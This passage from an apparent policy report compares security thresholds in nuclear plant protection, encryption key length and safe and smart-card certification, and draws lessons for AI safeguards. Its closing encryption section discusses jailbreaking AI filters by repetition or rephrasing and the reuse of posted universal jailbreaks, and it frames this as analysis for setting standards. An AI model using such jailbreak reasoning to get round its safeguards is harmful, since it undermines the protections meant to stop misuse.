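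The NRC's public description of the threat includes no such pass mark. Plants must defend with "high assurance", and each mock attack produces only a win or a loss. Three results are too few to estimate the probability that a plant would stop an attack. If the exercises were independent, a plant that stops 80% of attacks would win all three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a plant that stops only 50% would still do so one time in eight. The mock attackers plan around the particular plant's weak points, so beating them probably means more than beating an average attacker, but the exercises are still better for finding faults than for measuring how strong the defense is.

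In one inspection that GAO's staff watched, some or all of the attackers got into the protected area in each of the three mock attacks, and they reached their targets in two. Problems with the laser equipment and poorly trained referees left it unclear whether the guards had already "killed" those attackers. In two of the attacks, guards left posts that covered a breach in the perimeter once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat, although a real attack might have involved more people. The owner told GAO that it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant passed a second inspection.

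GAO also noticed problems that could make the exercises easier to pass. The attacks tended to begin soon after the agreed time window opened, and at one site an employee's gestures may have given away the targets. Each exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so the inner layers of defence might go untested.

### How the NRC set the threat

The NRC issued its first design basis threat for power reactors in 1977, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (9th Cir. 2009). That threat covered individuals and groups with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. In 1994 the NRC added vehicle bombs, after the bombing of the World Trade Center and an intrusion at a nuclear plant. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered interim security improvements, and in April 2003 it issued a new design basis threat with more attackers,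 more weapons and a larger vehicle bomb.

GAO examined how the 2003 version came about. The NRC's analysts began with intelligence reports on what terrorists had done. They screened out capabilities more likely to belong to a foreign army. For each remaining capability, they looked at which groups had used it, how often, in what kind of country, and against how well guarded a target. They also considered that terrorists would find it harder to prepare an attack in the United States than in a country with an active insurgency.

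Little of this intelligence concerned nuclear plants, so the analysts had to reason by analogy. They assumed an attacking force within the size range of most known terrorist cells, and judged that several cells like those of September 2001 would not necessarily combine to attack one plant. Some members of the public later argued for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001. The NRC replied that one government report had counted four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The attacks could therefore support assuming either 19 attackers or about five.

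In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to the industry, other agencies and affected states. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, objected to several parts, and GAO traced what happened to each.

| Part of the threat | Industry's objection to the draft | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | GAO reports none | Increase it to match most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
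| Vehicle bomb | Too unlikely, and some sites lacked the land for barriers | Reduce it to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Some too costly to defend against, or typical of an enemy state | Drop several of them | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Keep | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by screening staff |
| Weight each attacker carries | GAO reports none | Set it by how far attackers would rely on speed | Reduced |

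The analysts had good evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States and the other in captured terrorist training videos. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for removing them. In his written vote, one commissioner called them weapons of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the evidence showed an increased possibility of their use but asked whether private guards could reasonably defend against them.

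GAO found the process "generally logical and well defined", but was concerned that the same analysts had assessed the intelligence and collected the industry's comments, which created the appearance that the industry had shaped the threat definition. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis. Danielle Brian, who ran the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, telling Congress that the report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". GAO's evidence doesn't quite establish that, and NRC staff kept the violent insider in the definition despite the industry's objections.

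The Department of Energy has its own design basis threat for sites that terrorists might sabotage. It used intelligence similar to the NRC's to choose the number of attackers, but it included several weapons that the NRC left out, some of which the NRC's staff had considered and then dropped. The assumed attacker therefore depended on more than evidence about real attackers.

GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments. The NRC largely complied, and GAO has closed the recommendation as implemented. GAO also asked the NRC to set explicit criteria for what private guards could reasonably handle. NRC officials objected that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion, and the NRC gave much the same answer to public comments in 2007.

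The NRC had defined the 2003 threat by order, without the public procedure that a new regulation requires. The advocacy group Public Citizen and the Californian group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace challenged this in court, and the case became moot when the NRC agreed to write a regulation. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise its definition of the threat and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and attacks from the air. The resulting rule of March 2007 added attacks by several groups at once, waterborne bombs and cyber attacks, but not attacks from the air.

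### Where the owner's duty ends

An older regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses plant owners from defending against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. It dates from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. A court upheld it the next year, accepting that it was not practical to design a reactor to withstand every modern weapon and that the whole nation shares the risk of enemy attack.

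Industry representatives argued that this exclusion capped the design basis threat, so defending against anything stronger was the military's job. The NRC rejected this argument, saying that the threat depends on what attackers can do, regardless of who they are or who sent them. An attack is "beyond" the design basis threat if a private security force could not reasonably be expected to defend against it, and the NRC could raise the design basis threat if guards gained better weapons.

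This limit is sensible because the law restricts the weapons private guards can use, so it would be pointless to require them to stop an attack that only soldiers could stop. But if the regulator defines the attacker partly by what guards can stop, passing doesn't show that the plant could withstand every attack the analysts consider plausible, and someone else has to defend against the attacks the definition leaves out.

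The NRC relies on the state to defend plants against attacks beyond the design basis threat. It expects the plant's guards to keep responding as well as they can, with help from the police, the military and other agencies. Several commenters asked for a clear line between the owner's duty and the government's. The NRC said this was "neither possible nor desirable", and that everyone should respond with whatever they had. The NRC has no power to send troops to a plant. Mock attacks did not directly test how outside agencies would respond, and the 2007 rule sets no comparable test for the government's share of the defence.

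Attacks by aircraft were the hardest case. About 820 public comments supported shielding plants with steel beams and cables, or a similar barrier, to stop an airliner. The NRC refused to require such barriers. It argued that actively stopping an aircraft takes military weapons, that airport and airline security had improved, and that plants had already prepared to limit the damage from a crash. Its engineering studies of a few plants had found that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

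Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the state of New York challenged the rule. They argued that it did not adequately protect the public because it left out attacks that guards cannot fight off. Plants could put up steel barriers against aircraft without needing anti-aircraft weapons, they said, and the NRC had already required barriers against vehicles in 1994. They also suspected that "reasonable" meant "affordable". That would be unlawful, because the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, only when it considers measures that go further.

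In 2009 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the NRC. The majority compared an aircraft to a missile, because no attackers would survive the impact for guards to fight. It held that the NRC had treated the vehicle barriers as an extra precaution beyond adequate protection, so the 1994 rule did not oblige the agency to require barriers against aircraft. It also found no evidence that cost had driven the decision, and noted that adequate protection allows some risk.

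Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on aircraft. He accepted that the NRC could use a "reasonable expectation" standard to divide the work between guards and the state. But he thought the NRC's reassurance about crashes contradicted every study in the case record, including some the NRC had commissioned. One study included a warning of "serious damage if not total meltdown". The majority's ruling doesn't settle this disagreement, because the court was deciding only whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily, not whether it was right.

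The NRC did respond to the aircraft problem in other ways. In 2009 it required applicants for new reactors to assess how well their designs could avoid or limit the effects of an airliner crash. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), another rule that year required reactors to have procedures for specific aircraft threats.

### What the method depends on

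For a design basis threat, someone other than the plant's owner must estimate what the attacker can do. The NRC gets intelligence from other agencies, and its commissioners make the final decision on the threat. Without an outside body, whoever argues that a system is safe can also choose the attacker, as Clymer and colleagues did in their example AI safety case. Even an outside estimate can be wrong, and GAO warned that a plant's ability to defend itself is essentially limited to attacks similar to the design basis threat.

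The method also needs a test team that can imitate the attacker. This is feasible for a ground assault, because trained people can act out the tactics and carry simulated weapons. It is harder to check what happens when an attack is somewhat stronger than the one described. The NRC expects a plant's defences to weaken gradually in that case, but a test at a single level of threat can't show whether they would do so or collapse. By 2006 the commissioners had approved a voluntary exercise with stronger attackers for plants that clearly won their first two mock attacks. A series of such tests would show how much margin a plant has.

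Finally, someone must have the authority to revise the defined threat and make owners respond. The NRC reviewed the threat twice a year, and its inspectors stayed at a failing site until the owner fixed the problem or put temporary protection in place. Even so, plants had until 29 October 2004 to meet the 2003 threat, more than three years after the attacks that prompted it, although interim orders had brought some improvements sooner. The commissioners also wanted a period of "regulatory stability" afterwards so that owners could adjust. Such a slow pace would be a serious problem for AI safeguards, since attackers could get several generations of new models in three years.

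### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a broad overhaul of the NRC and its regulations, and on 23 June 2026 the NRC proposed major changes to nuclear security, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026). The full proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), appeared three days later. As of 16 July, the regulation's public description of the attackers, given above, had not changed.

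The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it wants to replace detailed requirements with a "performance-based" framework, in which owners have more freedom to choose their security measures as long as the plant achieves the required protection. Its *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* says this would reduce unnecessary burdens while maintaining strong protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the plan would let owners "dramatically weaken" their defences to save money.

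The protection a performance-based rule gives depends on how well the regulator can measure performance. An inspector can check on any day whether a required barrier is in place. If the owner may decide whether to build the barrier, the regulator has to rely more on mock attacks to find out whether the plant is safe without it. In the invented example, a plant that stopped only half of all attacks still had a one in eight chance of stopping three in a row. More frequent exercises and stronger mock attackers would help, but both would reduce the savings that the new rules are meant to bring.

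## Encryption: key length as a measure of attack cost

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to estimate how many people might attack a plant and what they would carry. Designers of encryption can avoid most of that guesswork by making an attack require more computation than any attacker could perform. They measure this computation in *bits of security*.

### Keys, exhaustive search and bits

A cipher scrambles a message using a *key*, a secret number without which nobody should be able to read the message. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key. The attacker can then try one key after another until the message makes sense, a method called *exhaustive search*. A key of n bits (zeros and ones) has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 10-bit key has 1,024 possible values, and an 11-bit key has 2,048. On average,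 the attacker finds the key after trying about half of the possible values.

Some ciphers have shortcuts that let an attacker break them with less work than trying every key. *Recommendation for Key Management*, the main guideline from the US standards agency NIST, therefore rates all ciphers on one scale. A cipher has X bits of security if breaking it takes about as much work as trying every X-bit key. For example, the older cipher Triple DES uses three 56-bit keys, or 168 bits in all, but a shortcut reduces its security to 112 bits. RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, needs a 3,072-bit key to reach 128 bits of security.

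### The dispute over 56 bits

In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published an IBM cipher as a proposed standard for federal agencies. It adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with a 56-bit key. Banks came to use DES for electronic transfers, and Landau describes it as the most widely used public cipher system of its time.

In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, Diffie and Hellman (1977) argued that the DES key was too short. According to O'Reilly's *Breaking DES*, they estimated that a machine costing $20 million could find a key in roughly a day. Testing all 2^56 keys in a day requires checking about 830 billion keys a second. The National Bureau of Standards' test equipment would have needed about 17,000 years, but an attacker can split the search among many chips.

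The bureau had already asked 20 outside experts about this at a workshop in August 1976. They concluded that a one-day machine would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not run before 1990 (Meissner, 1976, *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*). The two sides' cost estimates were therefore not far apart. The experts mainly doubted the timing, because nobody could yet make chips that were fast, dense, cheap and low in power all at once.

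Others put the cost of the search at ten times Diffie and Hellman's figure. Morris and colleagues concluded that a 56-bit key left little safety margin whichever figure was right. A tenfold difference in cost corresponds to about 3.3 bits of key length, since 2^3.3 is about 10. Four more bits would have raised the cost by more than the difference between the two estimates, and eight would have made the search 256 times as expensive.

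In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, ended the argument over whether 56-bit keys were secure by building a machine that could search all of them. O'Reilly, which published the group's book about the machine, reports that each custom chip held 24 search engines, each testing 2.5 million keys a second. According to Rambus, more than 37,000 engines were running when the machine found its first key, and the project cost less than $250,000. At 90 billion keys a second, searching all 2^56 keys (about 7.2 × 10^16) takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, and finding a key takes about four and a half days on average. The machine solved a public challenge in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. The following January, with help from nearly 100,000 ordinary PCs, it solved another in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

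No one is publicly known to have built such a machine before 1990, so the 1976 forecast was not absurd. But banks still relied on DES long after 1990, when the attack cost a small fraction of what either side had predicted.

### Choosing the number today

NIST now sets minimum strengths for federal agencies and announces years ahead when it will raise them. *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012) shows an earlier version of the schedule. Agencies could use 80 bits freely through 2010 and at their own risk through 2013, but not for new encryption after that. They could use 112 bits through 2030 and would need at least 128 from 2031.

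The 2020 edition of NIST's guideline, which is still in force, keeps the 2031 date. A draft revision, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), removes the dates and refers readers to a companion document. A draft of that companion, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), keeps the move to 128 bits for ciphers like DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), but relaxes the rule for older public-key methods such as RSA, which computers use to agree on keys and sign documents. NIST would discourage 112-bit versions of these methods after 2030 but not ban them.

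Barker and Roginsky's reason for the change is that future quantum computers could break the older public-key methods at any practical key length, so everyone has to replace them anyway. Requiring 128 bits first would force people to upgrade twice, and 112 bits does not seem to be in imminent danger. If attacks on 112 bits become practical, NIST will require the move to 128. According to NAESB, a North American energy standards body, NIST intends to ban even the 128-bit versions after 2035.

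How long a cipher will stay secure matters because an attacker can record an encrypted message today and break it years later. Barker and Barker use the example of a cipher that NIST expects to be secure until the end of 2050. Data that must stay secret for ten years should not be encrypted with that cipher after the end of 2040.

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul (2001) offer a method for choosing a key length for a future year. They start from known data about ciphers and state every assumption as a setting, which a reader who disagrees can change to recalculate the result. As a simple example of such a forecast, suppose 56 bits was just enough in 1982, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and attackers' budgets double every ten years. The required key then grows by 1/1.5 + 1/10, or about 0.77 bits a year, and reaches 93 bits in 2030.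 If computing power doubles every 12 months instead, the answer is 109 bits. A 128-bit key is longer than either forecast requires, so a planner can choose it without knowing which one is right.

Agencies must still judge how much margin to add. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists current minimums of 112 bits from NIST, 128 from the French and German agencies, and 256 from the US National Security Agency.

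### Thresholds defined by a reference problem

Quantum computers speed up attacks on some ciphers far more than on others, which makes a single number less useful as a measure of security. When NIST asked cryptographers for quantum-resistant schemes in 2016, it therefore set security categories, each tied to a reference problem. A scheme qualifies for a category if breaking it takes at least as many resources as solving that problem.

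| Category | Breaking the scheme must be at least as hard as | Approved example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a 128-bit key, as in AES-128 | ML-KEM-512 |
| 2 | Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function | ML-DSA-44 |
| 3 | Finding a 192-bit key, as in AES-192 | ML-KEM-768 |
| 4 | Finding a collision in a 384-bit hash function | None listed |
| 5 | Finding a 256-bit key, as in AES-256 | ML-KEM-1024 |

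A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and a collision is two different files with the same fingerprint. RSA with a 3,072-bit key has 128 bits of security against ordinary computers but fails even category 1, because a quantum computer could break it far more easily than it could find an AES-128 key.

With a reference problem, NIST doesn't have to predict how fast computers will become. A faster computer speeds up attacks on both the reference problem and the new scheme, so the comparison mostly holds. But someone still has to measure the computing resources for both attacks in the same unit, and cryptographers have argued for years about how to do that for one scheme.

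### Counting the cost of breaking Kyber-512

Kyber-512, which NIST has since renamed ML-KEM-512, is the smallest version of a system that lets two computers agree on a key over a public network. NIST puts it in category 1. In *Kyber security level* (2023), Daniel Bernstein, a prominent cryptographer who helped design the competing system NTRU Prime, accused NIST of exaggerating Kyber-512's strength.

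NIST started by estimating that the best attack takes about 2^137 operations, not counting memory access. That is 6 bits short of category 1, which implies that NIST puts the reference problem at about 2^143. But the attack must keep fetching data from scattered places in an enormous memory, which is slow and expensive. In a message quoted in *Structure of memory access in sieving* (2023), a discussion on NIST's mailing list, NIST's Ray Perlner put the low estimate of this added difficulty at about 20 bits. NIST also cited a figure of 40 bits, which it attributed to the NTRU Prime documentation. NIST's Dustin Moody thought it unlikely that memory would ever become cheap enough to drop Kyber-512 below category 1, barring major advances in code-breaking. *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* (Bernstein, 2022) quotes Moody's statement and disputes it.

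Bernstein agrees that memory adds greatly to the cost of an attack, but objects on his blog cr.yp.to (2023) that NIST multiplied two costs it should have added. Suppose, using the figures in *The Inability to Count Correctly* (2023), that each step of an attack takes 2^25 operations for computing and the equivalent of 2^35 for fetching data. Adding these gives barely more than 2^35, whereas multiplying gives 2^60. Memory therefore adds about 10 bits to the cost of computing, not 35. If fetching took only the equivalent of 2^30, memory would add about 5 bits, and a scheme that needed 6 to meet the required security level would fail.

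Bernstein also objects that NIST changed the unit of cost late in the process. In an earlier message, *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, he had called it unrealistic to count operations and ignore memory, but said that under NIST's rules a scheme that fell short by that measure did not meet category 1. In May 2024, he pointed to an improved attack by Zhao, Ding and Yang that he said makes the memory cost practically disappear (Bernstein, 2024). If he is right, and nothing else in the estimate changes, Kyber-512 is again 6 bits short of category 1.

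Bernstein's arithmetic is sound if NIST combined the figures as he describes, but NIST could still be right about the category, because memory needs to add only 6 bits to the difficulty of an attack. A 6-bit shortfall would also make little practical difference at present, since Kyber-512 would still be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 122-bit key. A billion machines, each a thousand times faster than the EFF's, would need almost two million years to try that many keys. The dispute matters more for the standard itself, because a threshold is of little use if the agency applying it can choose the unit of cost after seeing the result.

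Hallam-Baker (2024), in *security category reference*, found that the term "security category" did not appear in the document that the new Kyber standard cites for it. Barker and Barker's draft adds the definition.

### Why the measure works

Bits of security work well as a measure because cryptographers know the attack and can calculate how much computation it needs. For a good cipher, the best known attack is close to exhaustive search, and anyone can work out how long that takes on a given machine. Two competent people will get nearly the same answer, a level of agreement that red teams usually don't reach.

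The defender can also add a large safety margin with little overhead. Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key multiplies the attacker's work by 2^128 and makes encryption only slightly slower. Strengthening newer schemes adds somewhat more overhead. Regenscheid (2026) lists signatures of 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44 in category 2 and 4,595 bytes for ML-DSA-87 in category 5, so signatures at the strongest level are less than twice as large. A nuclear plant, by contrast, may need more guards for every attacker the regulator adds to the assumed attack.

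Such a large margin also makes it unnecessary to describe the attacker in detail. Neither a criminal nor a superpower could build enough machines to find a 128-bit key by exhaustive search. This is the clearest case of a threshold that does not depend on who the attacker is, although it still assumes that nobody has a much better method than exhaustive search.

### Where the number stops mattering

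Someone may find an attack that avoids most of the work the key length was supposed to require. The 2020 guideline's strength figures are maximum estimates based on known methods, and it warns that new attacks could leave some current algorithms completely insecure. SHA-1, a once widely used hash function, turned out to give less than 80 bits of security for signatures.

The attacker may also avoid the cipher. If a program encrypts a 256-bit key with AES-128 before storing it, the data has at most 128 bits of protection. Route Fifty's *If crypto keys aren't protected, they can't protect data* (2011) reports NIST's warning that guessing the password that protects a key may be far easier than breaking the cipher. Eight random lower-case letters have 26^8, or about 209 billion, combinations. A machine that tested passwords as fast as the EFF's machine tested keys would try them all in under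 three seconds. Software can also leak part of a key by accident. Barker and Barker say that people often break the rules for generating and handling keys, so the real protection may be lower than the table lists.

### Which conditions an AI safeguard meets

AI safeguards don't meet the first condition, because the best attack against them isn't known. Repeating a request until it succeeds is a crude equivalent of exhaustive search. Against a filter that blocks 99% of independent attempts, this takes about 100 tries, or 6.6 bits. Reaching even 40 bits would require a filter that lets through only about one attempt in a trillion. But a skilled attacker wouldn't rely on repetition, because a new way of phrasing the request might work almost every time.

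Testers therefore have to measure the effort an attack takes by experiment, in hours or, as FAR.AI does, in dollars. The result shows how much those testers needed, and someone with a better idea may need far less time or money. Ciphers have this problem too, but cryptographers can study a fixed, published design for decades, while developers replace AI models and their filters within months.

AI developers also lack an easy way to add a safety margin. Encryption gives the legitimate user a secret that the attacker doesn't have, so a longer key burdens the attacker far more than the user. An AI filter usually has no such secret and must distinguish a biologist from a terrorist by what they type, so a stricter filter burdens the biologist too. Some safeguards use keys, such as encryption of stored model weights or secure logins for vetted users. Their strength can be measured in bits of security,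 but that measure doesn't cover what a vetted user might do after logging in.

A successful attack on an AI safeguard is also easier to reuse than one on encryption. The EFF's machine had to run a new search for each DES key, but anyone can reuse a posted universal jailbreak without a new search. The cost of the first attack is therefore a poor guide to the cost of later ones.

A regulator could still borrow the idea of a reference problem by requiring a new model to be at least as hard to jailbreak as a named older one. Testers would attack both models with the same budget, so differences in the testers' skill would matter less. But they would have to agree beforehand on how to measure the effort spent, including failed attempts and help from other AI systems. The older model's safeguards would also get easier to beat as attackers learned about them, so a new model could pass while offering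 less protection than the older one did at its launch. A dated schedule like NIST's, with a higher requirement each year, could partly correct for this, but nobody can yet forecast progress in jailbreaking as well as Lenstra and Verheul could forecast the price of computing.

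## Safes and certified security products: rated resistance to attack

Testers rate a safe by attacking it and timing themselves, because nobody can calculate how long it will keep out a burglar. Evaluators of smart cards and other secure devices also attack the product, but they score the skill, information and equipment an attack needs as well as the time. AI red teams also have to attack a system to learn how well its safeguards resist, because they can't calculate this the way cryptographers can calculate the work needed to search for a key.

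### What a safe's rating means

The US testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL) rates burglary-resistant safes under UL 687, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011). The standard lists ten classes, most of them named with a code. TL stands for tools, TR for cutting torches and TX for explosives, and the number is the length of the attack in minutes. X6 means the testers attacked the body of the safe as well as the door. A TL-15 safe resisted tools for 15 minutes on its door and front face, while a TXTL-60X6 safe resisted tools, torches and explosives for an hour on every side.

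*Burglary Ratings*, a guide from the US retailer Safe and Vault Store, describes the test as an attack by a two-person crew that studies the blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. The crew usually picks two or three of more than fifty kinds of attack. It succeeds if it opens the door or cuts a six-square-inch hole right through. For TL-15, the crew uses hand tools, drills, punches, hammers and devices that apply pressure. For TL-30, it can also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. Only *net working time* counts, meaning time when a tool is on the safe, not pauses to think, rest or change a drill bit.

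The rating is not the time a burglary would take, though people often mistake it for that. Safe and Vault Store reports that its technicians, who open safes for customers, often need one to eight hours, depending on their skill, what they know about the safe, and luck. But a burglar with a tool outside the test might be much faster. The TL-30 test doesn't include torches, and UL's ratings for vault doors exclude explosives and the thermal lance, a burning bar that melts through steel. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* quotes the official wording for TL-15, which is only "a limited degree of protection".

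Insurers and other users set their own thresholds for how much protection is enough, since the rating doesn't specify one. Safe and Vault Store, drawing on conversations with insurance underwriters, considers a TL-15 safe suitable for contents worth up to $200,000 if the building has a burglar alarm, and up to $100,000 if it doesn't. For TL-30 the limits are $375,000 and $195,000. An alarm raises the limit because the safe then only has to hold until someone arrives. US military rules, as summarised by NAVFAC, the Navy's engineering command, are stricter about cash. They allow a TL-15 safe for sums between $7,500 and $50,000 and a TL-30 safe above that. Both schemes tie a measure of protection to a measure of what is at stake, which few AI companies do in their safety policies.

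Resistance also depends on whether the intruder needs to hide the break-in. DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* lists three ratings for the US government's vault doors: 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry, 30 man-minutes against covert entry and 10 man-minutes against forced entry. The same door is therefore rated to resist surreptitious entry for 120 times as long as forced entry.

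### Scoring an attack in points

The Common Criteria are an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The European Union based its first cybersecurity certification scheme on them (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026). Evaluators follow the Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), which has the same content as the international standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022, according to atsec (2024), a security testing firm. Evaluators score the *attack potential* an attack requires by adding up points for five factors.

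| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is impossible |
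| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is what a developer shares under a confidentiality agreement, and "critical" knowledge is known to only a few people. An "easy" window means less than a day of access to the product and fewer than ten samples. The total gives the level of attacker who could carry out the attack, and the product resists only attackers below that level.

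| Total for a successful attack | Attack potential it requires | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None of the rated levels |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

Before the evaluation, the product's security specification states which level of attacker the product should resist. The evaluator then searches published research, studies the design and attacks the product. The product fails if even one attack succeeds that an attacker at that level could carry out. The evaluator reports attacks that require a more capable attacker as *residual vulnerabilities*, known weaknesses that do not count against the product.

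Suppose an evaluator attacks a phone-operated office door lock that its maker says resists Moderate attackers. She spends six weeks finding a flaw in how the lock checks the phone's message and building an attack (7 points). The work needs an expert (6) and a service manual that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3). She uses four locks and needs a few minutes at the door (1), plus specialised equipment to read the lock's chip (4). The total is 21, which is High, so the lock passes. If she later finds the manual on a public website, the lock loses the 3 points for knowledge. The total falls to 18, which is Moderate, and the lock fails.

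Now suppose someone posts an app that carries out the whole attack. A layman can download it in minutes and run it on an ordinary phone, so only the point for access is left. The score drops from 18 to 1, even though the lock hasn't changed.

The table has no row for motivation. According to the methodology, motivation is in principle part of attack potential, but it is difficult to derive a probability of attack from it except at the extremes. A rating therefore measures how hard an attack is but not how many people will attempt it.

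### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method combines the effort of finding an attack with the effort of carrying it out, but smart-card evaluators score the two separately. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft update from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that people who rely on certificates need to know both how much effort it takes to demonstrate an attack and how much it takes once a script is on the internet. Evaluators assume that one attacker finds the attack and writes step-by-step instructions, which a different attacker then follows on another card.

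Thiebeauld (2015) scores an attack in which an expert extracts a secret AES key from a secure chip by statistical analysis.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a month, 3 | Less than a day, 3 |
| Expertise | Expert, 5 | Proficient, 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Critical, 6 | Public, 0 |
| Samples of the chip | Fewer than ten, 0 | Fewer than ten, 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised, 3 | Specialised, 4 |
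| Sum | 17 | 9 |

The evaluator adds the two sums to get 26. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, still lists separate bands for smart cards: a total below 16 earns no rating, 16 to 20 means the card resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. This chip therefore resists Moderate attackers. A day of work earns 3 points in the repeating column but only 1 in the finding column, so a card gets more credit for slowing every repetition than for delaying the first success.

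The score can fall in two ways as knowledge spreads. If the attack relied on a new technique, the evaluator counts the time and expertise spent inventing it only until a date set by the certification body, the organisation that issues the certificate. After that date, the technique counts as established. If an attacker with proficient skills could then adapt it to this chip within a week, finding the attack would score 13 and the total would be 22, one level lower. If someone published full instructions for attacking this particular chip, including its secret design details, only the 9 points for repeating the attack would remain, and the chip would earn no rating.

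Repeating the attack earns no points when a product stores the same master key in every card, because an attacker who extracts it from one card has broken them all. ENISA also gives the opposite case, in which each card has its own key and the operator cancels it within days of a reported loss, so a thief who needs a week to extract the key gets nothing useful.

### How far to trust a rating

A rating partly reflects who did the testing and how long they had. Evaluators find some weaknesses only because a document reminds them of a flaw they have seen before, a method Common Criteria describes as "not reproducible in approach". ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, after which evaluators may estimate how long an attack would take instead of completing it. A more skilled attacker, or one with a year to work, might find an attack that takes much less effort.

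Even once the attack is agreed, scoring it leaves room for judgment. Common Criteria says that its values "are not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose a number between two levels. Its own worked example is inconsistent. A user logs in with a code of at least four different digits, and simple runs such as 3456 are forbidden. That leaves 5,026 four-digit codes, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The system locks after too many failures, which limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours on average. The example scores this attack as 1 point, but the scoring table gives one point for the time and another for the "easy" access that the example assumes. The example then rates the result below Basic, although the table puts scores from 0 to 9 at Basic. The code fails either way, but such differences could determine whether a product passes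 when its score is nearer a boundary.

This discretion matters more because the maker of a product usually chooses and pays the laboratory. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, for example, describes testing as a service that helps manufacturers build buyers' confidence. A laboratory with a reputation for failing products may lose customers to a more lenient one. This incentive doesn't show that laboratories score generously, but in the door lock example, one generous judgment about a manual made the difference between certification and failure.

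Certification bodies are the main check on this. Under ENISA's rules, a laboratory has to justify any departure from the expected testing time, and the certification body decides the score if the laboratory and the developer cannot agree. The developer can also challenge the score before certification. If it disputes an estimate, the laboratory may have to do extra tests, which must not replace the other planned attacks. However, a developer has no reason to challenge a score that is too high, so only the certification body is likely to catch an overestimate.

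Ratings also go out of date. ENISA classes equipment mainly by price, as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. As prices fall, the same attack gets easier and its score should drop, but an old certificate still shows the old result. The French evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI cited the speed of progress as one reason smart cards needed their own table, and added that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly. In *Scheme Note 22* (2022), the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security tells evaluators to search public databases again if 30 days have passed between their last search and the final report. The repeat search can find flaws that become public during the evaluation, but not later ones. An expiry date at least forces a new evaluation, and monitoring products already on sale can reveal a broken one sooner.

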